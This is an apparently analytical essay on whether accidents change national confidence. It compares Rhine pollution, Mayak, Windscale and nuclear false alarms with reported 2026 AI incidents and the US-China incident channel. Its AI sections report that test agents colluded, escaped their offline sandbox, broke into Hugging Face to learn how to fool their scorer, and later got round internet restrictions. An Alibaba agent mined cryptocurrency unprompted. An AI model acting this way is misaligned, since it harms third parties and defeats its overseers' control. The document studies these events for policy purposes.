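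Ministers from the Rhine countries met on 12 November. The river's international commission (ICPR) describes what followed in *The Rhine* (2016). Eleven months after the fire, the ministers agreed to halve discharges of some 40 substances and cut heavy metals by 70 per cent between 1985 and 1995. The programme cost an estimated €13 billion from 1989 to 1995. A Swiss ordinance of 1991 required about 200 hazardous operations to assess their risks, and sites that store chemicals now need basins to catch contaminated water. Giger reports that pollution alerts on the river later fell from almost 60 a year to about 15.

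In 1992 European governments went on to adopt a binding convention on industrial accidents with effects across borders, though it did not enter into force until 2000. Capacity4dev's *Convention On The Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents (Helsinki, 1992)* notes that an earlier chemical accident at Seveso in Italy had also raised concern. All four steps came after the Sandoz fire, but they were taken by friendly neighbours whose river commission dated from 1950. The ministers' programme of 1987 also left each country to choose its own measures.

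The fourth case involves rivals but no disaster. On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed what officials call the Accidents Measures Agreement. Each side promised to:

- guard its nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use;
- tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war;
- warn the other if its early-warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create such a risk;
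- give notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory towards the other side.

American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 and scattered plutonium, but neither crash harmed the Soviet Union. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union came out of arms control talks that had begun in 1969. Each side feared that the other's accident would look like an attack, so they had a reason to agree without a shared disaster. A government could sign without doubting its own crews, since it would hear about the other side's accidents in return for promising to report its own. Neither side could inspect the other, and each judged for itself whether an incident was serious enough to report.

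### Famous accidents are a biased sample

Researchers mostly study accidents that had consequences, which makes accidents look more influential than they are. For example, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for lessons about AI, included Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in the nuclear power section of its list *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023). It left out the 1957 explosion of a waste tank at Mayak in the Urals, which ranks above Three Mile Island on the IAEA's scale of nuclear events but led to no treaty and was not publicly discussed for a long time.

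Even an unrelated event can have an effect. AI Impacts includes mad cow disease among its cases. The disease had nothing to do with genetically modified crops, but opposition to those crops rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and the European Union stopped approving them. If an unrelated scare can do this, the public's reaction is poor evidence of what anyone has learned about a technology.

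A disaster can get credit for an agreement it didn't cause. AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer as a result of the discovery of the hole over Antarctica, but governments adopted the convention in March 1985 and British scientists published the discovery in May. The hole did add urgency to the stricter Montreal Protocol of 1987. Norman thinks this was because the United Nations already had a forum for the talks and because DuPont, a leading manufacturer of the harmful chemicals, had found profitable substitutes. He also notes that governments agreed treaties on Antarctica and outer space before any major disaster there.

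### How confidence survives an accident

The simplest way to protect confidence is to hide the accident. Soviet officials did this after the waste tank at Mayak exploded in September 1957. Its cooling system had failed and the waste had dried out. The explosion had the force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT and spread radioactive material along a strip about 300 kilometres long. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people away over the next two years, often without telling them why. The Kyshtym disaster is named after the nearest town on the map, because maps did not show the city that served Mayak.

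Zhores Medvedev described the explosion in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had known about the accident since around 1960 but released its files only in 1977, after campaigners requested them. Critics suspected it of protecting the American nuclear industry, though nobody has proved this. So Soviet secrecy also kept Western experts confident about their own waste tanks.

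Less than two weeks after Mayak, a reactor that made plutonium caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report because he was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets and feared that the report would damage American trust. His government published a shorter account that emphasised the staff's errors of judgement. Withholding the full report probably helped Britain to get the nuclear cooperation agreement that the two countries signed in 1958. The report came out 30 years later.

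The Windscale staff had made some mistakes, but sometimes the person blamed has done nothing wrong. In April 1989 an explosion in a gun turret killed 47 sailors on the American battleship *Iowa*. The Navy concluded that one of the dead men had probably caused it deliberately. Scientists at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, then found that ramming the bags of gunpowder too far and too fast into the gun could set them off. In 1991 the Navy apologised to the man's family and said it could not determine the cause. It reversed its finding only because Congress insisted on an outside review.

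A quick repair can also end the discussion too soon. In November 1979, data simulating a Soviet missile attack got into the live warning system at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. Officers checked the radars and satellites within minutes and found no sign of an attack. NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate site. This was a sensible response to that fault, but the following June a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar caused two more false alarms.

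A rival's gloating gives leaders a reason to defend a system they might otherwise have criticised, as Gorbachev did in his television address after Chernobyl. Even a fair complaint can have this effect. After the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter about how dangerous it had been. American officials drafted a reply calling his complaint inaccurate and unacceptable, and Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the draft gratuitously insulting. Foreign criticism can therefore make leaders both readier to sign an agreement, as it did in 1986, and less ready to admit that their own system was at fault.

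### Near misses feel like successes

Leaders can also stay confident without hiding anything or blaming anyone, because a near-disaster looks like proof that the system works. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked business students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission went perfectly. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager whose spacecraft survived by luck about as highly as the one whose mission went perfectly, and rated the one whose mission failed lower, although all three had made the same decisions.

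In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to keep driving. They learned that there was a 95 per cent chance of a severe dust storm and that such a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels, for a combined 38 per cent chance of losing the rover. Half the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed.

| | Chose to drive on |
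|---|---|
| Told about the earlier storms | 75% |
| Not told about them | 13% |

Some of this difference may be reasonable, since a rover that has survived several storms is probably sturdier than one whose record is unknown. But both groups had the same official estimate of the danger. If that estimate was right, more than a third of rovers would survive two storms by luck alone, so a clean record should not have influenced people so much.

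Pieces of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank during most launches, and investigators later found pictures of this from 65 of the 79 missions they could check. With each safe landing, the foam seemed to NASA more like a maintenance problem than a danger to the crew. In January 2003, a piece of foam made a hole in the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and all seven astronauts died on the way home.

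In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the way people describe a near miss can change its effect. People whose homes had escaped earlier hurricanes were less inclined to protect themselves against the next one. They were more inclined to do so when the description also showed how close the damage had come, for example a tree falling on a neighbour's car. Officials could describe the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse either as an accident avoided or as one that nearly happened.

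These individuals made imaginary choices for small stakes, whereas a cabinet has advisers, opponents and more time. But it usually depends on reports from people who may already have decided that a near miss was a success.

### Can organisations learn from accidents?

The American political scientist Scott Sagan (1993) argued in *The Limits of Safety* that organisations in charge of dangerous technology learn badly. He found many close calls in the records of the US nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion and seemed to be a model of good control. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a guard at an airbase in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway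 flashing his headlights to stop them.

Sagan gave four reasons why such events teach less than they should:

- The causes are often unclear, so people interpret an accident in a way that fits what they already believe.
- Leaders have interests to protect, and they prefer explanations that put the blame on somebody junior.
- Operators who expect punishment do not report their mistakes, so managers never hear about many near misses.
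- Secrecy keeps lessons from other parts of the organisation and from outsiders who might ask awkward questions.

The nuclear industry before 1986 is a good example of all four. NASA is another. Investigators of the 2003 *Columbia* disaster found that the habits behind the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had returned.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more optimistic. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and aircraft carriers, all of which did dangerous work every day with very few serious accidents. People there reported their own mistakes because their superiors rewarded them for it. On one carrier, a sailor admitted losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted airborne aircraft and searched the deck, and the next day his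 commander praised him in a formal ceremony.

The US Navy's submarine force is a strong counterexample to Sagan's argument, because it is military, secretive and nuclear-powered. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. The last was the *Thresher*, which sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. The Navy then created SUBSAFE, a programme that checks and documents every part that keeps seawater out of a submarine. It has since lost one submarine, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not gone through the full programme.

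Airlines learned to use near misses as well. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 the government started a system that let crews from any airline report mistakes in confidence. NASA runs it rather than the aviation regulator, so the people who read the reports have no power to punish the crews.

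Civil aviation dealt with two of Sagan's obstacles, the fear of punishment and secrecy between organisations. It had an advantage that reactors and high-security laboratories lack. Aircraft make millions of flights a year, so investigators can find patterns in small errors and soon see whether a change has worked. Airlines also had a reason to share information with competitors, as American nuclear companies did after 1979, because a crash frightens every airline's passengers.

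Governments have gone further in aviation than with reactors. Since 1951 an annex to the main treaty on civil aviation has set rules for investigating crashes. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, but the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may send their own investigators. Under these rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. A government can therefore accept foreign investigators without admitting that its own system was at fault.

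## Have the AI incidents of 2026 lowered national confidence?

Outsiders also investigated the AI break-in of July 2026, but OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, decided what they could examine. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control such systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company chose the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their drafting. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

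### The July break-in

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack software, using weaker safeguards than its public products have. Agents that were supposed to work alone and offline contacted one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. No human had told them to do this. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

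The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined in anyway. The effort did not raise the agents' scores, because they were trying to beat a check that OpenAI had never installed.

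OpenAI had information that could have prevented the attack. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so they repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The engineer's warning after the near miss at Davis-Besse had also gone unheeded before the accident at Three Mile Island.

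Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after a security alert the day before. As with Chernobyl, the first public alarm came from those affected. But Soviet officials had kept quiet about an accident they already knew of, whereas OpenAI publicly admitted its agents' role on 21 July, the day after discovering it (OpenAI, 2026).

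Other companies had similar trouble. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, in some cases months earlier. It reported a fourth case in September. In *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wanted the companies to log such cases and let independent researchers study, or at least review, the most serious ones.

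These incidents did little direct harm, and OpenAI's main victim, Hugging Face, is also based in the United States, in New York. But more than one firm had incidents, which made it harder for the United States to blame them on a single careless company.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It traced the agents' behaviour to its own training, which rewards models for completing tasks. During one training run, agents increasingly tried to cheat by probing the systems around them, and the training reinforced the habit. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings, describes a systemic failure of both security and alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. OpenAI's explanation is closer to the Kemeny Commission's account of Three Mile Island than to the Soviet government's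 account of Chernobyl, because OpenAI blames the arrangements more than any individual.

OpenAI also made changes that slowed its work. It locked away the model most responsible and delayed training runs, including a two-week pause in August for training aimed at products. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got round the company's internet restrictions, and OpenAI then paused most work in which its most capable models use tools. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. Anthropic also suspended hacking tests by outsiders and some of its riskier training for several weeks.

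OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence of lost confidence at any company, since it gave up a release while its competitors were still selling new models. The August pauses are weaker evidence, because OpenAI began releasing an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, eight days after publishing its findings on the break-in. It had also given two reasons for its new safeguards, the incident and Astra's greater abilities, so it might have introduced some of them even without the incident.

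In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*, he wanted an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and international guardrails to prevent AI from going rogue. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would do the same. Neither man promised to slow down alone, which is what one would expect in a trust dilemma.

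The American nuclear companies that founded INPO also feared one another's accidents, but they weren't competing to build a better reactor, so AI companies have a stronger reason to hide their methods.

A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and strict rules can favour large firms that can afford to comply. But some of the warnings came from people with less to gain. In September an Anthropic researcher quit publicly over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, put the chance of that at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Both warnings appear in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are.

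### What the US government changed

Unlike the companies, President Trump told a Los Angeles audience by phone in September that "the whole thing is a hoax" and that robots would not be taking over. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reported on 14 September that he had pushed back against calls for safety rules for the third time in three days.

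The previous day, though, Duster (2026) had reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* that Trump was "not against some guardrails". He objected mainly to slowing down, and he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen.

On 29 September the White House published an executive order and a voluntary agreement with the leading AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies accepted internal controls, internal and outside audits, and board supervision. The government was considering making these commitments binding. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

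Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group was to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and the AI companies. On 3 December its members met the companies and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

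- By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models.
- By the same date, it is to announce a process for checking that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls.
- By that date it will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review whether it is keeping to the accord.

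The promise about unexpected access matches what happened in July so closely that the incidents probably influenced it. But the companies bear the cost, and the government cannot penalise a company that breaks the promise. The NRC's action plan after Three Mile Island also made private companies pay, but the agency could shut down a plant that didn't comply.

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the founding memorandum of 13 October concentrates on misuse by foreign governments, international criminal groups and fraudsters. These dangers are real, but no criminal was responsible for the July break-in. The government can worry mainly about what outsiders will do with American AI and still be confident in the Americans who build it.

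The administration also tried to improve AI's image by changing its name. Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" or "SI" in official communications. He later said the stock market regulator would make the term mandatory too, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Japanese utilities had also tried to reassure the public, and their promises eventually discouraged them from fixing known risks. Renaming AI does not by itself discourage anyone from fixing risks, but it does not make the technology safer either.

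Some evidence suggests that officials are more worried than the president sounds. One of the bills introduced in Congress by December would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. If officials already hold back models until they are satisfied, this informal practice is a more serious sign of doubt than the accord. But the practice could reflect fear of foreign hackers more than fear of the models themselves.

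### Inquiries and stalled bills

In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. It focused on one company, whereas the Kemeny Commission had examined the regulator as well as the plant's owner. At the end of the month, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC's inquiry had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, which would rule out the break-in as its cause.

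A member of Congress had already introduced a bill on 25 June that would make developers report dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Two days after OpenAI's admission, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

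The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have covered the break-in that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test, and OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible. Similarly, the early notification convention probably would not have covered Three Mile Island.

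In September senators discussed imposing a duty of care on AI companies, under which the commerce secretary could ask them for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By early December three proposals went further. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

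| Proposal | Main requirement | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for unintended actions by models | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Introduced by a Democratic senator |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent checks, but no binding federal safety standards | Democratic sponsor; the Republican who worked on the original had not signed on |

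The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would apply to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where one company's agents harm another company. Its limits on the growth of capabilities would let regulators forbid fully automated AI research. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, and Congress had passed none of the three.

In the House, more than two dozen members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to examine the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz opposed a special committee on AI but hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The article also quotes the Democratic senator John Hickenlooper complaining that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything."

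### Trump's remarks in November

In an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast five days after the midterm elections, Trump called the risks of AI manageable. According to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, but did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. At a summit of Asian and Pacific governments in Shenzhen later that month, he said "we have to watch it" and "have to be careful". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, also quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

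This was a change of tone from "hoax" to "manageable", but Trump had already accepted some guardrails in September. He also still portrayed China as reckless. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him telling CBS that the United States was leading and that "China has no guardrails, by the way". In Tan's terms, rating China's safety so far below America's widens the saviour premium, so admitting that a catastrophe is possible could make him more willing to race.

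Trump was wrong about China. Since 2023, its government has required companies to pass a security review and register their algorithms before offering many chatbots to the public. But those reviews mostly cover what a chatbot says, so a model could pass them and still behave as OpenAI's agents did.

### What Americans thought before and after July

American voters were worried about AI well before the attack on Hugging Face. The polls below used different questions and methods, so small differences between them mean little.

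| Date in 2026 | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | Pew Research Center | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly |
| May | Economist/YouGov | 71% say development is too fast |
| June | Pew Research Center | 52% are more concerned than excited |
| August | Rutgers University | 30% are angry about AI; 59% want strict regulation |
| September | Reuters/Ipsos | 55% say slowing down would be a good thing |
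| October | AP-NORC | 64% say development is too fast |

In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16 per cent of people said they were unsure. Among the rest, about 75 per cent thought in February that AI was advancing too quickly. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave a definite answer, and 64 per cent of them said "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The lower figure does not prove that worry fell, because people who are unsure in one poll might choose "about right" in another. But the polls show no sign of a jump after July, and the May figure in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) is the highest of the three.

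The best comparison is between Reuters/Ipsos polls that asked the same question over time. They found that 36 per cent of Americans saw AI as harmful to society in August and 39 per cent in September, the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The September poll surveyed 1,277 people, so chance alone could explain the three-point rise. Both polls also came after the July attack, so they are weak evidence of its immediate effect.

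Surveys that compare opinion over longer periods show a clearer rise in hostility to AI, but they cannot separate July from the other months they cover. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes had become less favourable after improving for two years. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in that survey thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 31 per cent a year earlier.

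Jobs and everyday irritations account for much of the worry. In a Pew survey reported by TechSpot, 71 per cent of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 per cent two years earlier. Still, about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

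Voters therefore had little confidence to lose, and they had been more doubtful than the president all along.

### How Beijing could read the incidents

Hugging Face and OpenAI are American companies, so for China the July attack was an accident abroad. Chinese leaders could easily blame it on private American firms racing one another under a president who dislikes regulation. This explanation is more persuasive than the Soviet account of Three Mile Island, because several American executives were publicly asking to be restrained, while Soviet officials had to make up the greed they blamed. It also gives Chinese leaders a ready excuse to distance themselves from the accident.

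But Beijing had officially recognised the danger of losing control of AI before the July incidents, so its warnings were not a reaction to them. A government safety framework published in 2024 included a warning that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from humans, and a 2025 revision gave the problem more attention. The framework is guidance that companies can ignore. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes are not under control. The government also added AI to its national emergency plan that year.

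China had also had a small incident. Around the start of 2026, researchers working with Alibaba reported in a technical paper that an agent called ROME had started mining cryptocurrency during training without being told to. Alibaba's own security system flagged the mining, which did little harm. Like OpenAI's agents, ROME had learned by earning rewards, so the explanation that private American firms had been reckless does not account for this incident.

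Chinese engineers have another reason to think the July attack concerns them. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to soon match its agents' hacking abilities, and Chinese companies publish some of the strongest downloadable models. A government that doubted its own developers would inspect the companies that train such agents and require them to report incidents to a regulator.

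Beijing's economic plans give it a reason to avoid that conclusion. In August 2025 the government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, which a general slowdown would conflict with. The army has similar incentives. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the army wants AI to speed up military decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries.

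Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how officials there discussed the American incidents among themselves. The Soviet Union's public account of Chernobyl differed sharply from what the Politburo heard in private, and Chinese officials could likewise be more or less worried about the American incidents than their public statements suggest.

### The two governments and the first three steps

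| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The accident becomes known | Yes, mainly because the companies disclosed it | The American incidents, yes; a minor one at home, through the researchers' own paper |
| Leaders trace it to their own system | Some members of Congress do; the president does not | Not shown; official warnings about loss of control came before July |
| Costly changes at home | By companies, some; by the government, few so far | Not shown; the main safeguards came before July |

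The United States passes the first step, but with an important weakness, because no federal law required the companies to disclose the July attack. OpenAI disclosed it after the victim had gone public. An incident with no outside victim might have stayed inside the company, as happened with the messages OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

The American government has done much less on the second step than it did after Three Mile Island. Nobody has appointed a body like the Kemeny Commission to examine AI, and the company under investigation set limits on the fullest independent investigation. Some lawmakers, such as Lieu and Moran, have drawn the wider lesson and want powers over the whole industry.

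The third step is the hardest to assess, because the burden has fallen on companies. OpenAI's pause in releasing models after July makes the incidents look much more important than they otherwise would, but a company can end a pause whenever it likes. The accord's first deadlines fall at the end of December, so nobody can yet tell whether the outside auditors will be independent or how much they will see.

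### Elections, a scandal and stronger models

Politics is the strongest alternative explanation for Trump's softer tone in November. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice. Many people oppose data centres, the large computer buildings that AI companies need, because of their noise and electricity use. Some of these voters might have been angry about a data centre near their home and never have heard of Hugging Face.

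The election could also make Congress more active in January. Democrats have promised hearings on many subjects, including how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But Trump will still be able to veto bills, and WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that he prefers to let the industry police itself.

In the same weeks, the head of a chip maker admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned on 12 November, and the company reinstated him 11 days later after political lobbying of its board. Members of both parties then pushed for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. The scandal hurt confidence in how Washington enforces its own rules, but it also turned attention back to the danger from China.

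Officials would have worried about more capable models even if every test had stayed within its limits. In early December the National Security Agency, which protects government communications, urged immediate action to upgrade encryption after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December the White House and the companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". No accident was involved, but the agency's urgency contrasted with the White House's calm, much as Trump's remarks differed from the reported practice of approving models before release.

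The companies' lobbying also began to influence policy before the public knew everything that had happened in July. The accord includes several of the audits and controls that Amodei had asked for, but not the industry-wide slowdown. The companies may have preferred a voluntary agreement to the laws taking shape in Congress. A government confident in its companies' competence could have signed the same accord to calm voters before an election five weeks away.

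The incidents' influence is easiest to see in the details of policy proposals. By December, American policy discussions included two ideas that were still only a promise by companies about models entering computer systems unexpectedly, and part of a discussion draft that would make developers liable for attacks their agents carry out on their own. The July break-in gave people a reason to write both, which an election or a scandal over chip sales would not have done.

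## How does the US-China AI incident channel compare with the 1986 conventions?

In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would warn each other about AI incidents. At the time, neither had publicly traced that year's incidents to his own country's system. This channel between rivals is the closest either country has come to the fourth step, an obligation to other states. The 1986 early notification convention is a useful standard for judging how much the agreement commits them to.

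### What the two governments promised

After Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Foreign Ministry released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both lists.

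The American and Chinese lists each describe the channel in one sentence, with almost identical wording. Both governments agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American list and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. The White House did not announce a starting date. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) points out that it also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

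The lists differ more on the talks accompanying the channel. The Americans wrote that the two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese wrote that the two sides agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026". The Americans also wrote, in the list that Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces, that the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's list contains no such agreement. A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing "respects the US side's wording", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*.

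Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency, says he described a direct channel through which either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. The words "serious" and "promptly" were not in the September lists. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the channel would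 cover incidents involving each country's own models, but on 12 November it still called the channel "proposed".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of Asian and Pacific governments. Xi asked for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and wanted it to stay under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when they would be negotiated.

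Bessent also told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

As of mid-November, officials had described the line but not yet built it. If one government later uses it, outsiders may not find out, because both have reasons to keep a warning private.

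### The channel and the convention, point by point

| | Early notification convention, 1986 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Treaty with 17 articles; a state can leave on a year's notice | One sentence in each government's summary of a summit |
| Trigger | A radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | "Incidents", undefined; Bessent added "serious" |
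| Content of a warning | Time, place, nature and cause of the accident, the release, the weather and protective measures, as far as known | Not specified |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | None in the lists; "promptly" in reports of Bessent's speech |
| Who receives it | The states that may be affected, and the IAEA | The other government; neither list names an office |
| Military systems | Covers military reactors but not nuclear weapons | Not mentioned; China's list promises a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces |
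| Outside body | The IAEA passes on warnings and information | None |
| Duties on companies | None directly; the state answers for facilities under its control | None |

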